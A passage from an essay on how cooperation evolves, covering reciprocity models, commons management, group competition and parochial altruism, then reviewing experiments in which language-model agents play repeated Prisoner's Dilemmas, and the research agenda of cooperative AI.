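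*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this search to public goods games with three players, in which a player with one good and one bad partner can't help only the good one. When contributions were multiplied by 2, 656 combinations of judging rule and behaviour kept cooperation stable. When they were multiplied by 1.1, so that cooperation produced very little, only 128 of them still did. In all 128, players contribute if both partners are good, and a good player withholds if exactly one is bad, because tolerating a single defector let defection start to spread.

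But a rule this strict can make recovery difficult. In twelve of the 128 combinations, if too many people had lost their good reputations, almost everyone ended up with a bad one, and cooperation did not return by itself. The model also assumes that everybody agrees about who is good. The Batek who kept feeding a man who did little work were more lenient than any of the 128 rules, perhaps because they had known him for years and could judge him by more than a label of good or bad.

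### Managing shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations, often without private ownership or state control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared them with others that had failed and described eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. The first is a clear boundary around the resource and the people entitled to use it. Without one, outsiders can take whatever the users save.

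Since at least 1517, the Swiss village of Törbel has had a rule that nobody may send more cows to its mountain pastures than they can feed through the winter. The rule is easy to check because neighbours know roughly how much hay each family has. A local official could fine anyone who broke it and keep half the fine. This payment explains why he would take the trouble to punish people, a question the laboratory game leaves open.

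Monitoring can also take almost no effort. Where farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next in line is already waiting at the gate and wants the current user to stop on time. Each farmer watches the one before him to protect his own turn, which also benefits everyone else.

Penalties in the lasting communities usually began small and grew with repeated or serious offences. A small fine allows for mistakes and emergencies, much as generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections. It also shows other users that someone is watching. This matters to conditional cooperators, who keep to a rule as long as they believe most others do. Ostrom found that users were more willing to comply if they had helped to make the rules and had a cheap way to settle disputes.

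Long-lasting communities may have cooperated well for other reasons, so her comparison doesn't prove that these features caused their success. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás (2010) checked the list against 91 later studies and found that it mostly held up, though these too were largely case studies. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) tested the link to individual behaviour more directly by having members of 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia play a public goods game. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and their members spent more time on patrol.

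In *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies*, Lehmann, Powers and van Schaik (2022) argue that as societies grow, they will need to rely more on small groups within bigger ones, local enforcement, central authorities that can compel people, and formal rules. Courts and police can make cooperation worthwhile between people who will never meet again, but someone must then make sure the police are honest.

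### Why help when nobody is watching?

None of these arrangements obviously applies when a student contributes to a shared pot, or punishes a free rider, among strangers whom the experimenter has promised never to identify. Supporters of **strong reciprocity**, including Fehr and the economist Herbert Gintis, think that people evolved to reward cooperators and punish defectors even when doing so leaves them worse off. They usually argue that this tendency evolved because groups with more strong reciprocators outcompeted other groups.

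Supporters' best evidence is Fehr and Gächter's experiment, because its players kept paying to punish people they would never meet again. Supporters can also answer the objection that players forget the game is anonymous. When Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) ran the ultimatum game with and without a chance to build a reputation, most players demanded more when others would learn what they had accepted. Players could evidently tell the two situations apart, and they still rejected low offers when no reputation was at stake.

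On the other side, Lehmann and colleagues expect natural selection to produce people who pursue their own and their relatives' interests, and who help others when they can expect to gain from it over a lifetime. Human interactions are mostly repeated, and in repeated games self-interested players can cooperate if they care enough about the future, know enough about past behaviour and don't know when the game will end. Lehmann and colleagues weigh the present against the future as

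(1 − δ) × present payoff + δ × future payoff,

where δ is the importance of the future, from 0 to 1. In the four-player public goods game with one unit each, defecting raises a player's payoff from 1.6 to 2.2 now, but lowers it to 1 in later rounds if the others respond by giving up. Contributing is then better whenever δ is above one half.

The same reasoning works in principle for groups of any size, but cooperation breaks down more easily in large ones. If each member accidentally fails to contribute 5% of the time, somebody fails in 19% of rounds in a group of four and in over 99% of rounds in a group of a hundred. A rule that everyone stops contributing after one failure would soon end cooperation in the larger group. Lehmann and colleagues answer that societies design better incentives, such as fines for individuals who don't contribute. Critics reply that someone had to create those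 institutions before they could make cooperation worthwhile.

Repeated games can also explain generosity in one-off encounters, if people can't tell whether they will meet again. Andrew Delton and colleagues (2011) showed this with simulations, and the donation game illustrates the reasoning. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, with b = 3 and c = 1. Defecting earns 3 whether or not the two meet again, while cooperating earns 2 in a single meeting and, as before, 20 if they keep meeting with probability 0.9. Someone who can't tell which game they are in should cooperate if the chance that it is the repeated one is more than one in eighteen. Selection could therefore favour people who help almost everyone, including some they will never see again.

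Habits can have the same effect within a lifetime. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand (2016) had some people play Prisoner's Dilemmas that usually lasted many rounds, and others play ones that usually ended after the first. Everyone then played one-shot games with strangers. Those who had played the long games gave more, trusted more and were more willing to punish selfishness. About twenty minutes of practice changed how people behaved when they had nothing to gain. A lifetime among neighbours might change behaviour much more, which would fit the wide differences between the societies Henrich studied. The Orma of Kenya recognised the public goods game at once and named it after *harambee*, their way of collecting money for village projects.

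Some of the apparent generosity in these experiments may be confusion about the game. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West (2013) told some players only that they were putting money into a "black box" that returned a sum according to a formula. These players didn't know they were in a group, yet their contributions started at a similar level and declined much as in the ordinary game. In later work with Claire El Mouden, they found that many people who matched the contributions of human partners also matched those of computers, which could not benefit from the money. Part of the decline in contributions may therefore come from players learning how the game works. But confusion doesn't explain punishment well, because players pay to take money from the particular people who gave least.

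Outside the laboratory, people give less when they don't know they are being studied. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) had a man hurriedly hand casino chips to people waiting at bus stops in Las Vegas while another stranger stood nearby. Nobody shared the chips unless they had been told it was an experiment. Gurven likewise found little evidence that people in small-scale societies punish wrongs done to somebody else.

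Two experiments from 2026 examined what drives punishment. *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment* used a one-shot public goods game with 320 players and found that people who preferred equal outcomes were no more likely than others to punish free riders. Dislike of inequality had been one of the main motives proposed for strong reciprocity, though anger at free riders could still motivate it. *When resources run short* tested onlookers who could pay to punish someone for dividing money unfairly. They spent more when the division was more unequal, but about a fifth less when resources were scarce, so they weighed the cost to themselves.

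The experiments show that many people will pay to punish a stranger without expecting anything in return. They are much weaker evidence that people evolved to do so because it helped their groups, since a tendency that usually benefits the punisher when people meet repeatedly would produce the same behavior in a single anonymous game. Learned habits and local norms better explain why people in Athens and Boston, or the Machiguenga and the whalers of Lamalera, behave so differently. People may still have evolved a readiness to learn such norms and to get angry when others break them, which both sides could accept.

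## Does competition between groups produce cooperation within them?

Like Darwin in his argument about tribes, many supporters of strong reciprocity think rivalry between groups made people willing to help strangers. Even though selfish members do better within each group, helping can spread if groups with many helpers win land or food often enough from groups with few.

The standard objection is that groups don't stay different for long. Suppose cooperators make up 80% of one group and 20% of another, in a population where the average is 50%. If migrants from the whole population replace a third of each group every generation, the first group falls to 70% and then 63%, while the second rises to 30% and then 37%. Defectors also become more common within both groups. Before long, the group that wins a contest has hardly more cooperators than the one that loses.

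Culture could keep groups different for longer. In **cultural group selection**, helpful behaviour spreads through culture instead of genes because it gives a group a competitive advantage (the blog Darwinian Business, 2018). If newcomers take up the local custom, the 80% group stays at 80% however many people move. The Hadza who changed camps behaved this way, giving about as much honey as their new camp-mates. But imitation can make groups alike. People who copy whoever is richest may copy the defectors in their own group, and a group that adopts a successful neighbour's customs soon competes with it on equal terms.

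### Cooperation by degrees

In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) compared the two main explanations for why people help strangers. One is rivalry between groups, and the other is that people evolved to treat any encounter as the possible start of a long relationship. They simulated each separately and then both together.

Their game has two players with one unit each. The first can give any part of her unit to the second, who receives double that amount. The second can then give any part of her own original unit to the first, and that gift doubles too. If both give their whole unit, each ends with 2, and if both give nothing, each keeps 1.

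In the donation game a player can only help or refuse, but here she can also give a little less than her partner did. A strategy therefore consists of an opening gift and a rule for responding to gifts of every size. These are three invented examples:

| Strategy | Response to 0 | Response to 0.5 | Response to 1 | Gift on which two such players settle | Each then earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
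| Escalating | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| De-escalating | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

**Ambiguous reciprocity** means giving more than a stingy partner gave but less than a generous one gave. Most models of reciprocity leave it out, but a small mutation can produce it. If the escalating player in the table answered a full gift with 0.9 instead of 1, her strategy would be ambiguous.

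Such mutants can get a foothold because once everybody gives the whole unit, a player's response to smaller gifts makes no difference and can drift by chance. Suppose the escalating players drift from giving 0.2 to a partner who gave nothing to giving 0.6, while still answering a full gift with a full gift. A partner who gives 0.8 would once have received 0.84 in return and ended with 1.88, less than the 2 she could earn by giving everything. Now she receives 0.92 and ends with 2.04, so ambiguous players gain by holding back.

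Ambiguous players don't last either. When two of the ambiguous players in the table are paired, each earns 1.5. A partner who gives nothing to one of them earns more, 1.6, because it still receives a gift of 0.3, which doubles to 0.6. De-escalating players take over, and gifts shrink to almost nothing.

Efferson and colleagues saw this sequence in simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 members each. When they allowed only escalating, de-escalating and exact copying responses, cooperation lasted under a wide range of conditions. When they also allowed ambiguous responses, cooperation often spread but never persisted. Increasing the number of meetings per pair from 100 to 1,000 had little or no effect, and cooperation stayed very low even when gifts were quadrupled instead of doubled. Letting players make mistakes didn't help either.

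This is a serious problem for explanations that rely on repeated meetings alone, but the simulated players had fewer options than people or vampire bats do. They responded only to a partner's latest gift and couldn't leave a bad partner or ask others about her.

### Why rivalry alone was not enough

In the second set of simulations, each individual played once with a member of its own group and once with a member of a neighbouring group. The two groups then sometimes competed, and the winner replaced the loser. The contest could represent a war, a struggle over a resource, or one group's culture displacing another's.

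Cooperation evolved only under a narrow combination of conditions. No more than 8 of the 24 members could migrate in each generation, because with 16 migrants the groups became too similar. The outcome of a contest had to depend very strongly on which group was richer. Members also had to migrate before playing the game. If they moved afterwards, they took their gains with them, and a cooperative group lost its advantage just before the contest.

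A winning group could also end up competing with its own offshoot. If it replaces its neighbour with a copy of itself and neither group moves, its next contest is against an equally cooperative group. In Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2022), a working-paper version of the study, cooperative groups in this situation compete with each other "while the uncooperative groups pair off to fight their own battles".

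Cooperation was much more robust when group members met repeatedly and groups also competed. It often evolved where neither process could support it alone, even with 16 migrants per group and even when every player began selfish. Repeated meetings made generous reciprocity profitable but left it vulnerable to drift. Competition between groups counteracted that weakness, because groups whose members still gave generously were richer than groups where giving had begun to decline, and they tended to win. Small differences between groups were enough, making up only about 4 to 7% of all the variation in strategies.

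The combination didn't always produce high cooperation. Efferson and colleagues describe large gains in three of the four main set-ups they graph, but not in the one where 16 members left after playing and before the contest.

### An experiment in Papua New Guinea

In the combined simulations, players evolved to open generously and escalate with members of their own group, but to open with small gifts and de-escalate with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues looked for this pattern among the Ngenika and the Perepka, two farming peoples who lived about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands. State institutions had little influence there, and nobody remembered any hostilities between the two groups.

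Each player received five kina, about half of a good day's wage for a casual labourer. The first mover sent between zero and five kina to a partner, and the experimenter doubled the gift. Before learning the amount, the second mover stated how much she would return for each of the six possible gifts, and the experimenter doubled the return too. Each pair played only once, and the players knew nothing about each other except which group the other belonged to.

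The results cover 73 first movers and 70 second movers, about half of them paired with someone from their own group. First movers' odds of choosing a larger gift were about six times as high with a partner from their own group as with an outsider. For second movers, the odds were nearly five times as high. Second movers in both kinds of pair returned more when they had received more, but they tended to return more than they received from a member of their own group and less than they received from an outsider.

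Expecting more in return might explain why first movers favoured their own group, but not why second movers did, since they had nothing further to gain.

However, both of the older explanations also predict that people will favour their own group. The experiment supports the combined explanation over the others only if the simulations are correct in showing that neither repeated meetings nor rivalry alone could have produced generous reciprocity. A custom of generosity towards one's own people, learned in childhood, could produce the same choices, whatever happened in human prehistory. Such a custom might have spread through cultural group selection, but an experiment with two groups at one point in time can't test that.

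Language models have no such prehistory, yet Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, found a similar boost in cooperation from combining repeated play with team rivalry in two of three small models. They had told agents in competing teams to raise their team's score.

### Competition between individuals

A population can be competitive without containing rival groups. Romano, Saral and De Dreu (2025), in *Reciprocity evolves more readily in competitive than cooperative socio-ecologies*, simulated individuals of two types, one that gains most from mutual cooperation and one that gains most from exploiting a cooperator. They called them Rousseauian and Hobbesian, after the philosophers' views of life without government. A player's payoffs depend on its type:

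| | Rousseauian player | Hobbesian player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 1 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 |

A Rousseauian does best by matching its partner's move, while a Hobbesian does best by defecting against cooperators and cooperating with defectors.

Populations of 240 players contained 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% Hobbesians. The possible strategies were to always cooperate, always defect, move at random, copy the partner's last move, or do the opposite of it. Pairs played between 2.5 and 100 rounds on average, depending on the simulation. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to pass on their strategies. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times, for 1,000 generations each time.

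When every player was Rousseauian, those who always cooperated did best. Copying did badly partly because copiers opened with a random move. Two unconditional cooperators earned 2 per round, while two copiers averaged 1 because they often repeated each other's defections. With 25% Hobbesians, unconditional cooperation still succeeded among the Rousseauians. With 50% or 75%, it collapsed and copying took over, especially in long games. Copying also evolved more readily among these Rousseauians than in an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The Hobbesians always did best by doing the opposite of what their partner had done.

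Reciprocity therefore did well in mixed populations, where it protected potential cooperators from exploiters, but lost in the most competitive population. Romano and colleagues used a model without contests between groups and ran no experiment with people. Unlike Darwin's idea, the one their model supports is that the danger of exploitation makes it worthwhile to remember what a partner did. The model also shows how exploiters can make reciprocity more common and unconditional generosity rarer.

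### Helping insiders and harming outsiders

Rivalry between groups may have made people hostile to outsiders as well as generous to their own group. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) modeled this combination, called **parochial altruism**. Altruists helped their group at a loss to themselves, and hostile individuals gave up the benefits of peaceful dealings with other groups. Neither trait did well alone, but the two could spread together because groups with many people who had both tended to win wars. Simulated populations usually settled into either peace, with few parochial altruists, or frequent war, with many.

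Some field evidence fits this model. Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr (2006) let onlookers in Papua New Guinea pay to punish people who had shared unfairly, and the onlookers spent more when the victim came from their own group. Michal Bauer and colleagues (2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies of people who had lived through wars and found that those exposed to violence tended to cooperate more within their communities afterwards. These studies suggest that conflict can strengthen local cooperation within a lifetime, but they can't show that ancient wars shaped human genes.

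People can favour their own group without wishing to harm anyone else. In Efferson and colleagues' simulations, players gave little to outsiders partly because those encounters hardly affected their success, so selection on how they treated outsiders was weak. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) let people contribute either to a pool that helped only their own group or to one that also hurt a rival group. Participants mostly chose the pool that did no harm.

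Bonobos, among our closest living relatives, can cooperate across group boundaries. Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* shows a female grooming a young male from a neighbouring group in the Congo. According to Science News Explores' *Bonobos cooperate across social groups*, the bonobos that cooperated most readily with outsiders also cooperated readily within their own group. Only one in seven that shared food with the other group had the favour returned. Cooperation within a group can evidently exist alongside friendly relations with its neighbours.

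Researchers dispute whether war was common enough in prehistory to drive human evolution. Bowles (2009) estimated from archaeological sites and records of hunter-gatherers that war caused about 14% of deaths, and argued that this was enough for self-sacrifice on behalf of one's group to evolve. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers and found that lone individuals had committed more than half of them. Most arose from personal or family disputes, accidents and similar causes rather than battles between groups. Wounds on a skeleton are also ambiguous evidence of war, because the attacker may have belonged to the victim's own group.

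Even a reliable death rate would not settle whether wars spread cooperation. Efferson and colleagues point out that researchers would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died. If cooperative groups mostly fought other cooperative groups, or if the bravest helpers died on the winning side, frequent wars could have done little to spread cooperation.

### When rivalry helps

In an experiment, competition between groups helped the bacteria that share siderophores. This is better evidence of cause and effect than human prehistory provides, because the researchers controlled which groups competed.

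Local competition can have the opposite effect. *Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others* compares local with global competition in a laboratory game where people could help or hurt strangers. People were more willing to hurt strangers when competition was local. Someone who competes mainly with the people nearby can get ahead by holding them back.

Rivalry between groups can also change incentives immediately, without any evolution. In the four-player public goods game, each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to the giver. Suppose the group is also competing for a prize of 40 tokens per member, and each extra token contributed raises its chance of winning by two percentage points. That adds 0.8 to the expected return, bringing it to 1.2 tokens, so the giver now gains by contributing. But if the other group responds by contributing just as much, neither becomes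 more likely to win. Both groups still benefit if the tokens fund something useful, such as an irrigation canal, but if they fund weapons, cooperation within each group can leave everyone worse off.

Competition between groups can cause cooperation within them, but only where cooperative groups win and keep what they gain. For humans, the most plausible explanation is that rivalry between groups helped preserve habits of reciprocity that repeated dealings had already made worthwhile. The evidence doesn't establish that this rivalry was usually violent.

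## Do today's AI agents reciprocate?

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of favours, grudges and game theory, instead of evolving in rival groups. Companies have begun to use them as agents that shop and negotiate for customers, so it matters whether an agent returns cooperation and whether it stops helping a partner that exploits it. Researchers have tested this mainly by having models play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

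### How a language model plays a repeated game

In these experiments, the model has no memory of earlier rounds, so before every move the researcher's program sends it a new prompt with the rules, the moves so far and a request for a choice. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), for example, the game has the same payoffs as Axelrod's tournaments, but the prompt calls the two moves option J and option F. The prompt states that the game lasts ten rounds, and in round 7 it lists both players' moves from the first six rounds. The program finds the model's choice in its reply, adds it to the history and sends the next prompt.

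The letters replace "cooperate" and "defect" because those words might influence the choice. The program also varies the letters and their order. Replies are partly random, so the same model can make different moves after the same history.

An agent's choice can be hard to identify in a free-text reply. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had their program ask up to twice more if it couldn't find a choice, then record a defection if it still couldn't find one. Recording defections this way can only lower the measured rate of cooperation, and they required that it happen in no more than 2% of decisions.

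### After cooperation and after defection

The simplest way to measure reciprocity is to compare how often a player cooperates after its partner has cooperated and after its partner has defected. Tit-for-tat would score 100% and 0%. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The figures below, for ten of the models, combine ten games about cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games:

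| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | 6.4 |
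| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

The two Claude models played much like tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its partner did. Llama cooperated more with partners that had just defected, so a partner could gain by exploiting it.

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they cooperated after fewer than 3% of defections. But a low rate is not evidence of a grudge, because tit-for-tat never cooperates straight after a defection. Affonso classes GPT-4.1 as a reciprocator, although it cooperated after defections less often than Gemini 3 Pro. A model would show a grudge by continuing to defect after its partner had gone back to cooperating.

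Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Opus 4.6, but these two models did not face the same opponents. Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played both each other and fixed strategies. The other nine, including Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial of each pairing. Comparisons among the sixteen are fairer, and they show large differences between versions. Cooperation fell across OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini), but rose across successive Google Flash models, from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8%. A company that upgrades its agent to the next version could therefore see a large change in how much it cooperates, and these figures may not hold for newer models.

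The models also differed in the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than 54% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of tenth rounds. Affonso suggests that Opus may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that the model may simply not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. Its usual responses would also produce about the same figure. If 59% of its opponents cooperated in round 9 and Opus answered them at the rates in the table, it would cooperate in about 57% of final rounds.

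### Habit that looks like reciprocity

The gap between the two percentages can be misleading if players tend to repeat themselves. Suppose two copies of a model read the same instructions and usually open with the same move. Each then repeats its own last move 80% of the time, whatever the other does. For one of them, a hundred rounds might look like this:

| Previous round | Number of rounds | Player cooperates next |
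|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 45 | 36 (80%) |
| Only the player cooperated | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Both defected | 45 | 9 (20%) |

The player ignores its partner completely, yet it appears to reciprocate strongly. It cooperates in 37 of the 50 rounds after its partner cooperated (74%), and in 13 of the 50 after its partner defected (26%). We can see the mistake by comparing only rounds that followed the same move by the player. If it cooperated last time, it cooperates again 80% of the time whatever its partner did.

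Han and colleagues separate the two influences in this way. Let p<sub>CD</sub> be the chance that a player cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, and so on for the other three outcomes. Then

reciprocity = ½[(p<sub>CC</sub> − p<sub>CD</sub>) + (p<sub>DC</sub> − p<sub>DD</sub>)]

**persistence** = ½[(p<sub>CC</sub> − p<sub>DC</sub>) + (p<sub>CD</sub> − p<sub>DD</sub>)].

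Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move on the player's next move, and persistence is the effect of the player's own last move. Tit-for-tat scores 1 for reciprocity and 0 for persistence. The invented player scores 0 for reciprocity and 0.6 for persistence.

They had five models each play against a copy of itself, in 10,000 games of ten rounds:

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
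| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 |

All five models' choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's, though for Claude Haiku the difference was small. Four of the five still reciprocated to some extent.

However, a model can have high persistence without copying its own last move. Han and colleagues told half the players "You are cooperative" and the other half "You are selfish", and the scores above combine both halves. If one instruction made a model cooperate in every round and the other made it defect in every round, its persistence would be 1 even if it ignored the history. Qwen3's cooperation rate differed by at least 68 percentage points between the two instructions, which probably explains much of its score.

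In Affonso's experiment, Opus 4.6 cooperated in at least 99% of first rounds but after only 4.5% of its opponents' defections. Habit can't explain this, because if it had merely repeated its own moves, it would have kept cooperating with opponents that defected.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports all four probabilities for the models in its tournaments, so the same formulas apply. When each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.54 for reciprocity and 0.37 for persistence, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.54 and 0.36, so both responded more to their partners' last moves than to their own. But in a later tournament, played mostly among language models, GPT-4o mini scored 0.34 for reciprocity and 0.49 for persistence. How strongly a model reciprocates evidently depends on its opponents, and probably on its instructions.

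### When successful strategies spread

Most of Payne and Alloui-Cros's seven tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of two language models and ten simple programs, including tit-for-tat. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every player met every other, and those with higher scores had more copies in the next. The models knew how likely the game was to end after each round and had to explain each move before making it.

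The payoffs were again Axelrod's, so cooperating with a tit-for-tat player paid only if the game was likely to continue. The second and third columns give the average total that a player would earn against tit-for-tat by always cooperating or always defecting, ignoring a 30-round limit:

| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
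|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini changed its behaviour when cooperation no longer benefited it, but GPT-4o mini didn't. In the shortest games, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, GPT-4o mini did slightly better, ending with 3 copies to Gemini's 2.

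Claude 3 Haiku also played in the tournament that consisted mostly of language models. After a partner exploited it, it cooperated again 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and used a rule that exaggerated differences in score, so the final populations are weaker evidence than the models' nearly 32,000 individual moves.

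Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested written strategies instead of single moves, using a method Willis and colleagues introduced in 2025. Four models each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, then turned them into programs. Each agent in simulated populations of 12 had one of these three attitudes and played a randomly chosen strategy of that kind in each match. Agents with higher payoffs left more copies, until one attitude took over.

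Each model was asked for strategies in three ways, which made 12 combinations of model and prompt. When the three attitudes started with equal numbers, the cooperative one took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations. It took over in more than half the runs in only two, but this understates how well cooperation did. With the plainest prompt, neutral strategies cooperated with each other in 88 to 100% of rounds, so agents usually cooperated even when the neutral attitude took over. Aggressive agents took over in 2 to 27% of runs, always less than the one third expected by chance.

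The successful strategies were mostly conditional. With the plainest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in every round, but with aggressive strategies in fewer than 3% of rounds. They earned 3 points per round when playing each other, while an aggressive strategy earned only about 1.1 against them. The same advantage lets tit-for-tat resist defectors.

Mistakes weakened that advantage. When Zúñiga Bolívar reversed 10% of moves, aggressive agents took over more often in all 12 combinations, and the cooperative attitude came first in only 7. When aggressive agents also started with 8 of the 12 places, they won between 52% and 77% of runs. Having a model criticise and rewrite its strategies also made the aggressive ones more competitive. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they went from earning 61% as much as the cooperative ones to 91%.

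The prompt told the model whether to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, so these results show which of the model's strategies do well, but not which kind it would choose for itself.

An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), now mainly of historical interest, tested indirect reciprocity and let the more successful agents shape the next generation. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. This order did not hold in later studies. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than Gemini in every tournament that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran with it. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of Zúñiga Bolívar's four models, but GPT-5 Mini and Nano were among the least cooperative in Affonso's comparison.

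Newer models don't necessarily make cooperation more likely either. Willis and colleagues later simulated hundreds of agents whose strategies spread through culture, and found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the population. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the larger population or the different way strategies spread explains the disagreement.

### Have the models just read about the game?

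The models' training data almost certainly includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat. Neutral letters replace the names of the moves, but the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are easy to recognise. A model might reciprocate only because so many textbooks recommend it.

Payne and Alloui-Cros think memory can't explain much of what they saw. Their models weren't told when a game would end and sometimes faced random players or other language models, for which the literature offered no ready answer. Models that had presumably read much the same literature also played differently. In one of the shortest games, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end but cooperated to build trust.

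This rules out every model reciting the same answer, but each may still rely on general advice in its training data. Textbooks also advise defecting when there is no future, so Gemini could have learned it there. Zúñiga Bolívar's results partly address this concern, because one of the three prompts disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation, and cooperative strategies still took over most often for all four models. However, each model then had to translate its strategy back into the Prisoner's Dilemma.

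For anyone deciding whether to use an agent, how it learned to reciprocate matters less than whether it also does so in unfamiliar situations. People also learn norms from others and can still apply them to a new partner or a new kind of favour.

### Wording, language and stakes

Han and colleagues found that AI agents' reciprocity and cooperation may not persist when the same game is played in different units. They described the payoffs as penalties and multiplied them all by the same number, which they varied from 0.01 to 1,000. Like switching from dollars to cents, this leaves the best strategy unchanged. Yet Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged from 37% to 45%.

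The size of this effect varied with the language of the prompt. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the model to maximise its reward, so the differences may come from the wording rather than the language.

Instructions about character could also backfire. At every scale, Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more after reading "You are selfish" than after reading "You are cooperative". Han and colleagues couldn't establish why. The game's story may have mattered, because it was a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police. A single cooperation rate describes a model under one prompt, so a buyer can't treat it as the model's character.

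The experiments also can't show how a model behaves when something is at stake, because the points are worth nothing outside the prompt, even when the penalties are multiplied by 1,000. Affonso acknowledges that researchers still need to test whether these tendencies carry over to ordinary conversation with real money involved.

Reciprocating is also easier in a short game, because the prompt lists the options, gives their payoffs and records every move by the partner. An agent dealing with a supplier over months would have to notice for itself that a late delivery might be a defection, decide whether it was an accident, and remember it when placing the next order. Longer tasks and real incidents are a better test of whether an agent can do this.

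## Which of these mechanisms can be built into AI systems?

Most of the mechanisms that support cooperation among animals and people have a counterpart in software, but some are much easier to copy than others. Designers can give agents lasting names and memories, keep shared records of how agents behave, penalise defection, and choose what training rewards. They therefore don't have to rely on whatever habits of reciprocity a language model picks up from human writing.

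### Cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposes a research programme on these questions. It defines cooperative AI as research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Much AI research had aimed to make individual systems more intelligent. The paper calls for more work on four things that groups need: understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions, from informal norms to legal systems.

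Dafoe and colleagues illustrated commitment with a car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may be willing to make room, but only if the car won't stay in the gap. If a self-driving car could make a binding promise to move on, both could benefit. Dafoe and colleagues also warned that the same abilities can help agents exclude or coerce others. A short article by Dafoe and others in *Nature* in 2021 brought the programme to a wider readership.

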